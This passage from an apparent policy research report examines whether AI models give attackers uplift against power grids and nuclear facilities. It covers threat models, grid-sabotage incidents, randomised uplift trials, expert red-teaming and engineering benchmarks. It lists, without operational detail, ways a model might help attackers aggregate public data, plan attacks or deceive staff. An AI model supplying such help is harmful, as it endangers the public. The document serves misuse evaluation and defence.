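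Because people can combine separate facts about infrastructure, it is more important to protect the few scarce details that a compilation needs to be complete, as CEII is meant to do. Hiding ordinary facts makes less sense, because there are too many of them and the public needs most of them. Researchers can also work with partly disguised data, as Hines and colleagues did. Another option is to put controls on the models themselves.

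How much AI helps people aggregate public information is still mostly argued about rather than measured, and a trial could easily give a misleading answer. If the control group has only one afternoon with a search engine, a large difference between the groups may show only that the model reads faster. The control group might catch up if it had two weeks. In that case, the model could help an attacker in a hurry a great deal but would add little for one with plenty of time.

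## Who might gain from a model's help, and at what stage?

How much an attacker gains by using a model to read public documents faster also depends on what the attacker already knows and on whether finding a structural failure point was the hard part of causing damage. Security specialists set out these assumptions in a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what they would have to do and what would follow. Governments and AI developers have published parts of such threat models for infrastructure, but these parts do not yet form a coherent whole.

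Attackers range in ability from novices with no engineering training, through skilled individuals and organised groups, to states. An attack has four broad stages: gathering information, choosing a target, gaining access to it and acting. Finding failure points belongs to the first two stages, so an attacker could get very good help with it from a model and still be unable to gain access.

### Sorting attackers by ability

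Official descriptions of the threat usually sort attackers by sponsor or motive. In *Testimony of Michael Ball*, Ball (2025) told a US House subcommittee that nation states, sophisticated criminals and hacktivists (hackers with a political cause) all pose persistent threats to the North American grid. Ball heads the E-ISAC, the centre through which the continent's electricity companies share security information. Most of the testimony concerns hacking, a separate problem from structural weakness. Ball said he knew of no loss of power in North America attributed to a cyberattack, and of no specific, credible and imminent cyber or physical threat to the grid.

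*From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism* (Humpal, 2026) covers 194 attacks and foiled plots by domestic extremists against US infrastructure and related businesses between 1970 and mid-2025, and sorts the attackers by ideology. Environmental and animal-rights extremists account for 142 incidents, and far-right and anti-government extremists for 52. Humpal recorded each incident's target, method and outcome, among other details, but not how much the people involved knew about engineering or how they chose the target.

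Neither source can show which attackers lacked knowledge that a model could supply, but what each kind of attacker already has suggests roughly how much a model might help. A state has its own engineers and intelligence services, so a model that explains how loads or power flows redistribute probably adds little. States may gain more at other stages. According to Ball, North Korean workers use AI tools and invented identities to get remote jobs at North American companies, which give them high-level access to networks. An organised group can divide the reading among its members, so a model mostly saves labour.

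It is harder to say whether a novice or a skilled individual would gain more. A novice has more to learn but is less able to notice a wrong answer. A skilled individual knows what to ask and can catch some mistakes, but may already know much of what the model would explain. Insiders don't fit on this scale, because an employee with modest skills may have drawings and access that a more skilled outsider lacks.

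### The Department of Energy's assessment

The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024) announced an interim assessment that the department's security office had prepared with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and energy companies. The assessment describes ten broad sets of uses for AI in the energy sector and four categories of risk. Three concern AI that energy companies use themselves: it might fail by accident, someone might attack it, or someone might tamper with the software behind it. The fourth, "hostile applications of AI", covers attackers' own use of AI.

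The assessment's main point about the early stages of an attack, quoted by Hedreen (2024) for S&P Global, is that software that scans documents for weak points "can reduce the amount of time and manpower" that reconnaissance takes. The office added that hostile actors may find uses for AI whether or not energy companies adopt it.

Software that reads quickly would plausibly save an attacker some reading. But that does not show how much it would save or which attackers would benefit, and the saving matters little if something other than reconnaissance was holding them back.

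The office promised an updated assessment by the end of 2024 but does not appear to have published one. It had also planned to examine the aggregation problem, or how public energy data might affect security once people can use AI on it. In February 2026 it issued its first strategic plan, which covers cyberattacks, physical attacks and natural disasters (CSIS, *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, 2026) but is not a new assessment of what AI adds.

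Other departments had similar difficulties. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reviewed the first AI risk assessments for all 16 US critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, and for one subsector. None of the 17 assessments measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be. The agencies said they had only 90 days, and GAO also blamed incomplete guidance from the Department of Homeland Security. New assessments were due in January 2025. GAO's recommendation to improve the guidance was still open in February 2026, and the department expected to finish the work by the end of March 2027.

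### What the nuclear security workshops concluded

A more detailed discussion comes from civilian nuclear power. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) summarises workshops that the Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Experts in AI and nuclear security discussed whether advanced AI could give malicious people unique help in causing high-consequence harm. They considered the physical and cyber security of facilities and materials, but left out weapons design because it is hard to make progress on without classified information.

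The nuclear experts consistently named two outcomes as the most severe: theft of material in a form and quantity potentially usable in a nuclear device, and sabotage that seriously harms people and the environment. Both require access to the stored material or to critical systems inside a facility.

Nuclear operators use "defence in depth", several independent layers of physical and cyber security, so that no layer is a single point of failure. They give the most sensitive targets the strictest protection. They also rely partly on secrecy, restricting details of layouts, transport schedules and security systems to make it harder for an attacker to choose a target and plan an attack.

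The experts identified three capabilities that could in theory weaken this protection:

- A model might combine large amounts of scattered public data and infer something about a facility's operations, layout or suppliers, which would lower the expertise and resources an attacker needs.
- It might help an attacker to develop and refine plans, including by simulating different possibilities.
- It might produce convincing false messages or data to deceive staff, or help an attacker find and exploit a disloyal insider.

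The first two capabilities apply to gathering information and choosing, although planning also extends into the later stages. The third applies mainly to access. The Forum calls the list preliminary and says the same capabilities matter for other critical infrastructure. It also says all three depend on retrieving and combining information. The nuclear industry has long been open with the public, and that openness may have been less risky when people had to request documents and read them by hand.

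Overall, the Forum thinks AI may act as an "accelerant" of existing threats more than as a source of new ones. It also argues that the main bottleneck is getting hold of high-quality nuclear material, and that a lack of dangerous knowledge holds attackers back less. While evaluators in biology or chemistry can often point to knowledge that is dangerous in itself, dangerous knowledge in nuclear security is hard to separate from the defences of particular facilities. The Forum therefore suggests that testing and strengthening those defences may deserve more attention than model capabilities.

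These conclusions come from discussion rather than experiments, and the Forum acknowledges that secrecy makes it hard for AI developers to learn what realistic threats look like. Its members build the models, so a conclusion that assigns much of the work to nuclear facilities suits them, although the Forum also lists possible safeguards on models. It lists building a shared threat model as future work.

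The bottleneck argument is strongest for theft, because no amount of knowledge replaces the material. For sabotage, the main barrier is access to critical systems, which a nuclear site protects with many layers. Much other infrastructure has far less protection because it is spread over long distances or has to be open to the public. If access is a smaller barrier there, lack of knowledge may be a larger part of what stops an attacker.

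### Is finding the failure point the hard part?

Better analysis from a model may change little if people can already do damage without sophisticated analysis. Most recorded sabotage has been simple, and Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) argues that the systems AI agents may one day threaten are already vulnerable to much simpler adversaries.

People often interfere with the grid, according to official counts. Humpal reports that the Department of Homeland Security counted 163 direct physical attacks on the US grid in 2022, 77% more than the year before. Morehouse (2024), in *Tensions at home and abroad pose growing threat to US grid*, gives a figure of 185 reports of mostly physical attacks or threats in 2023, based on an analysis of Department of Energy data. In the western grid, companies reported 220 physical incidents in 2024, up from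 107 in 2023, according to WECC's *State of the Interconnection 2025* (2025).

Most of these incidents were minor. WECC, which oversees the reliability of the western grid, attributes most of the 2024 increase to small incidents that one organisation reported. Its total includes theft, vandalism and suspicious activity, and very few incidents interrupted supply or otherwise affected the grid. The E-ISAC ranks incidents from Level 0 to Level 3, and much less than 1% of those in 2024 reached Level 3.

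Attacks and plots by extremists are much rarer. Humpal's 194 cases average about three and a half a year over the whole period. The 38 cases since the start of 2020 average about seven a year. He warns that foiled plots are far more likely to appear in public records now than in the 1970s and 1980s, so part of the long-term rise may come from better documentation.

IEEE Spectrum's *Rising Attacks on Power Grids Push Utilities to Prepare* describes an attack in Berlin on 3 January 2026 that caused a five-day blackout affecting 45,000 households. Two further incidents followed on 1 September, in the east and west of Germany. Neither caused a general power outage, according to the Associated Press' *German authorities probe suspected sabotage after 2 power substation disruptions* (2026), but Machine reports that one of them knocked 4,200 megawatts of generating capacity offline.

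Police arrested a 48-year-old man who claimed responsibility for a series of attacks on the grid. The headline of Abendzeitung's *Über 160 Sabotageziele?* (2026) raises the possibility that there were more than 160 targets. Federal prosecutors took over the case on 10 September. They are treating it as sabotage against the constitutional order and have not alleged that it was directed from abroad, according to Großwald's *Federal Prosecutor Takes Over the Grid-Sabotage Case as Constitutional Sabotage* (2026). In October a judge at the Federal Court of Justice put the arrest warrant into effect, as dpa-AFX reported in *Sabotage am Stromnetz* (2026).

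If the allegations are true, one person without state backing was able to repeatedly find targets and act against them. This supports the view that identifying targets was not the bottleneck, at least for causing disruption. But the targets may have been hard to choose even though the means were simple. The suspect may have spent months on research, or may have already known the subject. Until investigators publish how he chose the targets and what tools he used, we can't tell from this case whether an AI model would have made a difference.

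The incident counts can also support the opposite conclusion. If it were easy to find the parts whose failure would spread, more attacks might have led to cascades. Perhaps most attackers choose their targets badly, and a model could help them choose better. Or perhaps the grid's redundancy absorbs most attacks, and most of the people behind the incidents are thieves and vandals who never wanted a blackout. We can't tell from the counts which explanation is right. They do suggest that who might gain from a model's help depends on the outcome in question, since predicting what else will fail may take much more knowledge than breaking something, which may take no special knowledge at all.

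The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that past attackers are the wrong group to study, because they managed without AI. If a model makes it easier to gather and understand information, as the Department of Energy and the Forum both expect, people who would have given up might go further. More people would then be capable of an attack, even if the most capable gained nothing.

The share of would-be attackers who complete every stage is the product of the shares who pass each one. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% choose a target well and 5% of those get through all the later stages, so 1% succeed. If a model raises the 20% to 40%, then 2% succeed, and the number of successes doubles even though access and action remain much harder than choosing. But if 90% could already choose well, 4.5% would succeed, and a model that helped everyone choose well could raise that only to 5%. So besides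 knowing that access is the hardest stage, evaluators need to know how many people fail at choosing without a model's help.

The calculation assumes that people the model helps do as well in the later stages as everyone else. That is probably too pessimistic, because someone who needs a chatbot to explain redundancy is likely to lack other skills too.

### Evidence that would decide between them

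Failed plots could show at what stage people get stuck. If most plotters picked an important target but failed to reach it, or the police caught them first, the bottleneck argument would look stronger. If many badly misjudged what would happen if their target were lost, a model could help more. Researchers could check for both patterns in indictments, plea agreements and sentencing documents, the kinds of records Humpal used. Prosecutors increasingly have access to suspects' devices, so some cases may also show whether a suspect used a model, and for what.

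People who gave up early because they did not understand the subject rarely appear in court records. The records therefore tend to understate the importance of knowledge, and they mostly leave out the people who might get further if information were easier to synthesize.

Trends in attacks would be more direct evidence, but they are slow to emerge and noisy. If models were enabling more people to carry out attacks, there should be more attacks by people without relevant training, and a larger share of attacks should have consequences beyond the damaged part. Serious incidents are so rare that a rise from two in one year to four in the next could easily be chance. Changes in reporting also make trends harder to interpret, as they did in WECC's figures.

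Controlled trials can cover people missing from the records. Researchers can give novices and specialists the same questions about an invented system, with and without a model, and compare how many in each group answer correctly. This would test only the first two stages. Security exercises at real facilities could test access separately. Demonstrations that models will produce a plan, such as the covert test GAO published in November 2026, do not measure how many people could already have made one.

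### What a threat model has to specify

A usable threat model has to state the actor, the stage, the baseline, the outcome and the severity. The claim that "AI could help attackers find weak points" is too vague to test because it specifies little beyond the stage.

An evaluation should specify the actor's training, time, money and any inside access. The Forum's usual term, "malicious actor", covers both a teenager and a foreign intelligence service, and the same model could help one a great deal and the other not at all. The evaluation should be equally specific about the stage of the attack. A result about gathering information should not be treated as a result about the whole attack, since the attacker may fail at the next step.

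The baseline for the grid has to include more than search engines and textbooks because, according to Humpal, extremist networks were already sharing guides online in the 2010s.

An outcome should be something an evaluator can recognise when it happens. The nuclear experts' two outcomes are clear enough for a threat model, but nobody can ethically test for them. An evaluator has to choose a safer substitute, such as whether people correctly explain how a failure spreads in a synthetic test system, and then argue that the results are evidence about the real harm. That argument is often the weakest part of the threat model, because a person can do well on the substitute and still fail to gain access.

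How much uplift is acceptable depends on the severity of the harm. A small increase in the chance of a regional blackout may matter more than a large increase in vandalism, so a threat model has to specify how many people would lose a service, for how long, and with what risk to life. Electricity companies already start from consequences in design basis threat exercises, in which a company identifies the consequences it considers unacceptable and then works out which upgrades would prevent them. Ball told Congress that the E-ISAC has run more than 25 workshops on the method since 2017. AI developers could start from the same consequences and ask which of them a model makes more likely, and which people it would help to cause them.

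## How is uplift measured?

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial, the method medical researchers use to test drugs. Researchers recruit people like those in the threat model, divide them at random into groups called arms, and give every arm the same task. One arm has access to the AI model, while the control arm works without it and provides an estimate of the counterfactual baseline. The completed studies closest to the infrastructure question come from biology and weapons-related fields.

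### How a trial works

Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, because people who choose the model differ in other ways from those who don't. Technically confident volunteers, for example, would probably choose the model, and would probably have done better without it too. Random assignment spreads these people across both groups, and statistical analysis can account for any imbalance that remains by chance.

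*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows what measuring uplift takes in practice. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model behind chatbots.) Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five biology tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to several leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to have access to only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models beforehand.

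Keeping the control arm free of AI is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, warns that search engines increasingly include AI, that participants can use a chatbot after hours, and that people who know each other may share information. Any of these would make the model look less useful than it is. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's computers and network. Four people in the control arm still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

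The control arm also has to match the decision the trial will inform. An arm with no AI shows what AI adds to ordinary searching. A developer deciding whether to release a new model may instead need a control arm with last year's model, since a malicious user would already have that.

The task must be neither too easy nor too hard, because a trial reveals little about uplift if almost everyone in the control arm succeeds or almost everyone in both arms fails. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends a task that very few people can complete without AI. It also suggests splitting the task into segments that participants can attempt even after failing an earlier one, so that researchers can see where people get stuck.

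A grader who expects the model to help may unintentionally mark its users generously. Blinding prevents this by hiding which arm each piece of work came from. Hong and colleagues measured success with laboratory instruments and fixed pass marks, and mixed the samples from both arms before anyone assessed them. They lowered one pass mark after the trial, but the analysts did not yet know who had been in which arm, so they could not have chosen a mark that favoured either. Participants cannot be blinded because they know whether they have a chatbot. Some people in a control arm may become discouraged, and others may work harder to prove themselves.

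Researchers should also register their plan before they see any results, and name the primary outcome that will decide the main question. This is called preregistration. Without it, they could measure 20 things and report whichever came out best.

In the laboratory trial, whether the result on one task was statistically significant depended on which participants were counted. The main analysis included everyone and counted dropouts as failures, because people who drop out may be the ones the model failed to help. By that measure, 68.8% of the model arm succeeded, against 55.3% of the control arm. This fell just short of statistical significance, the usual test of whether chance alone could easily explain a difference. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The researchers had chosen the main analysis before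 they learned who was in which arm, so they could not switch to the one with the larger difference.

### Turning the results into a number

The effect is the success rate in the model arm (p1) minus the success rate in the control arm (p0). If 25% succeed with the model and 10% without it, the effect is 15 percentage points. Researchers also report the ratio, p1 ÷ p0, which is 2.5 in this example.

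A third measure, the odds ratio, compares the number of successes per failure with and without the model. With the model there is one success for every three failures, and without it one for every nine, so the odds ratio is 3. All three measures describe the same result, but a reader who mistakes the odds ratio for a ratio of success rates will overestimate the effect.

A ratio can also make a tiny change look large. A model that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.3% triples it, but adds only two successes for every thousand people who try.

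Every result has a margin of error, because a trial includes only some of the people it is meant to represent. Researchers express it as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of repeated trials. For a difference between two success rates, with n1 and n0 people in the arms, an approximate interval is:

(p1 − p0) ± 1.96 × √[p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p0(1 − p0)/n0]

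If the interval includes zero, the trial has not shown that the model makes a difference.

A model may also save people time without changing how many eventually succeed, so time is a useful second outcome. Averaging only the times of people who finish can make a helpful model look worse, because slow participants who finish only with its help raise its arm's average. Researchers can avoid this by counting everyone who has not finished by the deadline as having taken the full period. Using a measure of this kind, Hong and colleagues found that the model arm succeeded at one task about six days earlier than the control arm.

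### Why small trials cannot rule uplift out

Before a trial starts, its designers have to accept some risk of two kinds of error. A 5% significance level means a 5% chance of a false alarm if the model makes no difference. A power of 80% means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a chosen size if it is real. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] ÷ (p1 − p0)²

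The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. In an invented example, evaluators expect 10% of the control arm to succeed and want to detect a rise to 25%. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0225, or about 97 people per arm. To detect a rise from 10% to 15%, they need 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 683 per arm. Detecting an effect a third as large takes about seven times as many people, mainly because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

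Few trials are that large. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists who had run studies of how AI affects human performance, in fields from biosecurity to education. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. If a trial of the median size has 55 people per arm and a 10% success rate in the control arm, it has an 80% chance of detecting the model's effect only if the model raises the success rate to about 31% or more.

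A small trial that finds no effect is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose two of the 20 people in each arm succeed. The measured effect is zero, but the 95% interval runs from about −19 to +19 percentage points, though the formula is only rough with so few successes. The result is consistent with a model that doesn't help at all and with one that nearly triples the success rate, from 10% to 29%. To rule out uplift that matters, evaluators have to decide how large an effect would matter and then run a trial big enough for the whole interval to fall below it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks researchers to state clearly what their experiment has the power to show.

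Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory. Three of the five people with an AI model completed a biology procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. The sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The researchers concluded that studies like this should largely abandon formal hypothesis tests, because people and circumstances vary too much, and should instead record in detail how people use the model. While preparing the pilot, for example, they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with video and voice kept telling volunteers to press red buttons that the equipment did not have.

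Observations like that can explain why a model helps or fails to help, which success rates alone can't. But anyone deciding whether to release a model also needs numbers that show how much it helps.

### Two trials with different answers

In the laboratory trial, the model arm did no better than the control arm on the primary outcome, completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants in the model arm succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction to a success rate more than two and a half times that of the control arm. The 95% interval for the absolute difference, calculated from these counts, is roughly −10 to +7 percentage points, so a rise of 20 points is very unlikely under the conditions of the trial.

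The trial was designed to detect a rise of about that size. Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would give 90% power with about 75 people per arm. The work turned out to be much harder than they expected. At the control arm's actual success rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial did find signs of a smaller benefit. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the model arm. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% chance of at least some benefit. The researchers added this analysis afterwards, so it deserves less weight than the primary outcome.

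*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, found a large effect on computer-based tasks. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants alternated between using AI models and using only the internet, and the other 47 stayed in one condition. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, an increase by a factor of about 3.4. The researchers describe people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

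The study has some weaknesses, but they probably do not explain such a large difference. The ten people who alternated did so in a fixed pattern rather than at random, and a few participants found test questions online. The researchers also could not rule out that people in the control condition secretly used AI, though this would have made the effect look smaller.

The two studies' results differ partly because they tested different abilities. The computer-based tasks required knowledge and reasoning, while the laboratory tasks also required manual skill. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to learn from text.

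Another reason is that the laboratory trial's primary outcome required success at several tasks in a row. Suppose a person has to pass three independent stages, and a model raises the chance of passing each from 40% to 50%. The chance of passing all three almost doubles, from 6.4% to 12.5%, but so few people succeed in either arm that a trial would need about 360 people per arm to detect the change reliably. The computer-based study scored each problem separately, so it could detect smaller gains.

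Measured uplift also depends on which sources the control group has. On one of the eight sets, people with AI scored lower than people without it, 53% against 58%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that problem, and they suspect that this removed much of the AI group's advantage. If so, much of the uplift on the other sets may have come from AI helping people find the right information, and a control group with an expert's reading list might have done much better on them.

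Participants in both studies also got less help from the models than they could have. On most of the computer-based sets, the best model on its own scored higher than novices with access to models. In the laboratory, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image to one, although people who used the models more did not do noticeably better.

The results are compatible if AI helps novices a great deal with written problems but only modestly with practical work. Explaining how a failure spreads through a structure is desk work, so the computer-based study is probably the better guide to that part of the infrastructure question. Neither study covered the later stages of an attack, which are gaining access and acting. Both used models from mid-2025, and today's stronger models may help people considerably more.

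### How much uplift is too much?

A statistically significant effect can still be too small to matter, so evaluators also need a threshold for its size. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set one in advance for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift. The researchers, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, tested a model before its release, using 527 participants who had at most a limited education in the relevant field. The participants wrote plans for fictional scenarios of serious misuse, which nobody carried out.

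Each of the four fields had three groups. One group worked without the model, and another had access to it from the start. The third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model's help on the second. At least four experts scored each plan without knowing whether the model had contributed.

The researchers counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, amounted to at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. They found material uplift in the radiological field but not in the other three. After further safety training and updates to its content filters, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest.

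Fixing the rule beforehand makes it harder for a developer to explain away an unwelcome result. The comparisons behind the rule are less convincing. The researchers tried to balance the groups by earlier experience with AI models, but their main text does not mention random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The revision test has a more basic problem because no group revised its plan without the model. Most people could improve a plan with a second day to work on it, so the test can't separate the model's help from the benefit of extra time.

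The rule also makes false alarms rare, but it misses some real effects. With about 45 people per group in each field, a result below the threshold does not rule out uplift.

### The 2026 guidelines

In May 2026, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposed common standards for such trials, with 33 guidelines under five principles. Four principles concern whether a trial measures the ability it is meant to measure, whether the model caused the difference between groups, to whom the result applies, and whether the statistics support the conclusion. The fifth is that other people should be able to check the work.

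Researchers should measure participants' experience with AI before assigning them to groups, give both groups the same software apart from the AI, and log who actually uses the AI. They should report the size of the effect with its uncertainty interval and state exactly which people, task, period and comparison it applies to.

The most demanding guideline sets the statistical significance level for new claims about the effects of AI at 0.5% instead of the usual 5%, because wrong early results in a young field can set a bad precedent. At 80% power, the trial designed to detect a rise from 10% to 25% would then need about 165 people per arm instead of 97, and the trial for a rise from 10% to 15% would need about 1,159 instead of 683.

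A strict significance level makes sense for testing a claim that AI improves productivity, where a false alarm may lead companies to waste money. It is harder to justify for misuse, where missing a real effect could be much worse than restricting a model unnecessarily. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities may reasonably prefer a looser level, provided they choose it in advance and report the full confidence interval.

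The guidelines also criticise the label "human uplift study". It specifies neither the study's design nor the quantity researchers are estimating, and "uplift" implies that AI improves performance, when it may have no effect or make performance worse. Organisations also use the word differently; OpenAI, for example, has applied it to the difference between one version of a model and the next. The guidelines favour a plain description, such as a randomised trial of a named system's effect on a stated outcome. Paskov and colleagues agree that the label is a misnomer, but keep it because policy specialists already use it.

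Hong and colleagues registered a one-sided main test, which checks only for improvement, so it could not have identified a harmful effect as significant. Researchers can reduce the risk of confusion by defining uplift as a change that can be positive or negative and testing for both.

Openness is a harder standard to meet because the guidelines ask researchers to share their data, materials and code, and the materials of a misuse trial may be dangerous. For security or commercial reasons, the specialists did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed. Independent reviewers with confidential access could check some of this work, though the public would have to trust them. The guidelines also still need testing, since nobody has yet shown that following them improves research.

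### What cheaper tests can show

Trials take months to plan and run, so developers can't repeat one for every new model and rely heavily on quicker tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compares trials with automated tests and with red-teaming, in which experts play an adversary and probe the model for dangerous help. The table lists the methods in order, starting with the one that measures uplift most directly.

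| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | The average effect of the model on the people, task and period studied | The effect on very different users, or of a later model |
| Expert red-teaming | What skilled and determined testers can get from the model | How much ordinary users gain, or what the testers could have done without it |
| Model-only tasks | Whether the model can complete a long piece of work by itself | Whether a person would use it well, or needed it |
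| Question sets | What the model knows, compared with other models or with experts | Whether a person would ask the right questions and could act on the answers |

A comparison without random assignment, such as the one by Gupta and colleagues, belongs between the first two rows. This order applies when each method is done well. A trial with ten people, or one whose control group secretly uses chatbots, may be less informative than careful red-teaming.

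Question sets and model-only tasks are quick and easy to repeat, which makes them useful for comparing successive models, but they can overstate or understate uplift. On one question set in Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone scored 61%, while novices using them scored only 42%. On another, the novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. In Gupta and colleagues' study, experts rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level in all four fields, but the study found material uplift in only one.

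Model-only tests may become a better guide to uplift as models get better at working alone. A novice who can hand a whole task to the model needs less skill to benefit, so the result depends mostly on what the model can do. These tests would still not show what the novice could have achieved without the model.

Red-teaming is the better method when a few exceptional users matter more than the average. A trial with 150 novices may include nobody as persistent or as skilled with AI as the most dangerous user, and even if it did, averaging would obscure that person's result. But Zhang points out that red-teaming results depend heavily on who the testers are and what resources they have. Two teams may therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

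Cheap tests are more convincing when they find a danger than when they don't. A poor score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the evaluator did too little elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance on a task. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe, according to Zhang. A large trial can rule out effects above a certain size, but only for the people, tasks and models it included.

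Developers can combine the methods by running cheap tests on every model and trials only on those that raise concern. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest using a few large trials to find out exactly where AI helps people, then building automated tests around those points. This would tie the cheap tests more closely to what people can actually do. Researchers would still need to repeat the trials periodically, because where people need help will change as the models improve and people get better at using them.

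## How well do current models do the engineering?

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, are among the cheaper ways to test what a model can do alone or with software. Researchers have published many for structures and power grids since 2025.

Most of these benchmarks give the model a complete description of a structure or grid and test whether it can calculate the forces or power flows. Finding a structural failure point also takes judgement about what to include in the description, which losses are worth studying and whether the result is believable. The engineers who rated the I-35W bridge could do the arithmetic, but they left out the gusset plates. Current models are very good at calculation, particularly when they can run ordinary engineering software. Fewer tests measure anything close to judgement, and models generally do worse on them.

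### From beams to building frames

Calculating the forces on a beam's two supports is one of the first problems engineering students solve. Together, the supports must push up as hard as the load pushes down, and the support nearer the load carries more of it. If a 10-metre beam carries a load of 10 kilonewtons (roughly the weight of a small car) two metres from its left end, the left support carries 8 kilonewtons and the right support carries 2.

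Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, posed eight problems of this kind to Llama-3.3 70B, which anyone can download. They moved the load along the beam one metre at a time and repeated each version 500 times. For a beam with a support at each end, the model was right 87% of the time on average when the load acted at a single point, and 73% to 76% when they combined two loads. When part of the beam overhung its support, accuracy fell below 10% in the worst case. In one wrong answer, the model assumed that the two supports shared the load equally. In another, it set up the right equations but made an algebra mistake.

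The researchers then had the same model write a short program for OpenSeesPy, a free structural analysis package, and let the package do the arithmetic. The model got more than 99% right when its instructions included a complete worked example.

A few months earlier, *Integrating Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis* (Liang, Talebi Kalaleh and Mei, 2025) had used the same division of labour on frames, the skeletons of columns and beams that hold up many buildings. The study tested models on its own set of 20 word problems about small frames. GPT-4o, paired with the software, solved all of them, while GPT-4 solved 85% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 80%. Llama-3.3, which was nearly perfect on beams, solved only 30%, even with a solved example and instructions from structural engineers.

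Larger frames need longer programs, and one error can make the whole model wrong. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits the work among several agents to limit such errors. Each agent is an AI model with one narrow job. One extracts the dimensions from the description, one plans the order of construction, and others place the joints, members and loads or write the code. Automatic checks look for duplicate or unconnected parts and send faulty work back. The researchers ran the system ten times on each of 20 two-dimensional frames. It was correct in 198 of the 200 runs, failing once on each of two frames. Each problem took between 75 and 194 seconds and cost about two cents.

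For comparison, they gave the same descriptions to two general-purpose models and asked each for a complete program. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 37%, and GPT-4o never succeeded. GPT-4o scored 100% in one study and 0% in the other, which shows how much performance depends on the size of the problem and the help the model gets.

In June 2026, much of the same team moved to three dimensions in *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (Geng, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). They tested the system on ten irregular frames, including L-shaped plans, stepped upper floors and open atriums. A run counted as correct only if every response they monitored was within 1% of the value from a model the team built by hand. On average, 90% of runs were correct, with ten runs of each frame. The system mostly failed by giving a member the wrong properties, leaving out a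 load or adding an extra one.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, working without the multi-agent system, scored 0% on all ten frames. These scores are weaker evidence about their grasp of mechanics than they seem, because SAP2000, the commercial program in the test, loads a script only if its table names match exactly. Just 4% of GPT-5.4's scripts loaded, against 47% of Gemini's. Unlike the multi-agent system, the two general-purpose models had no template of the correct syntax in their instructions. But they also made mistakes that better syntax would not have fixed. In one run GPT-5.4 stretched an atrium across the full width of the building, and Gemini left out many of the beams.

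Real requests to an engineer involve more than one calculation, so *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process, from request to final report. Nine AI models attempted 50 standard tasks three times each. With only generic tools, they produced a structural model in 87% of attempts, but it matched the reference structure in only 25% of attempts, and only 22% passed every check. With specialised tools and guidance, 82.9% of attempts passed. GLM-5.2 did best at 97.3%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 91.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 86.7%.

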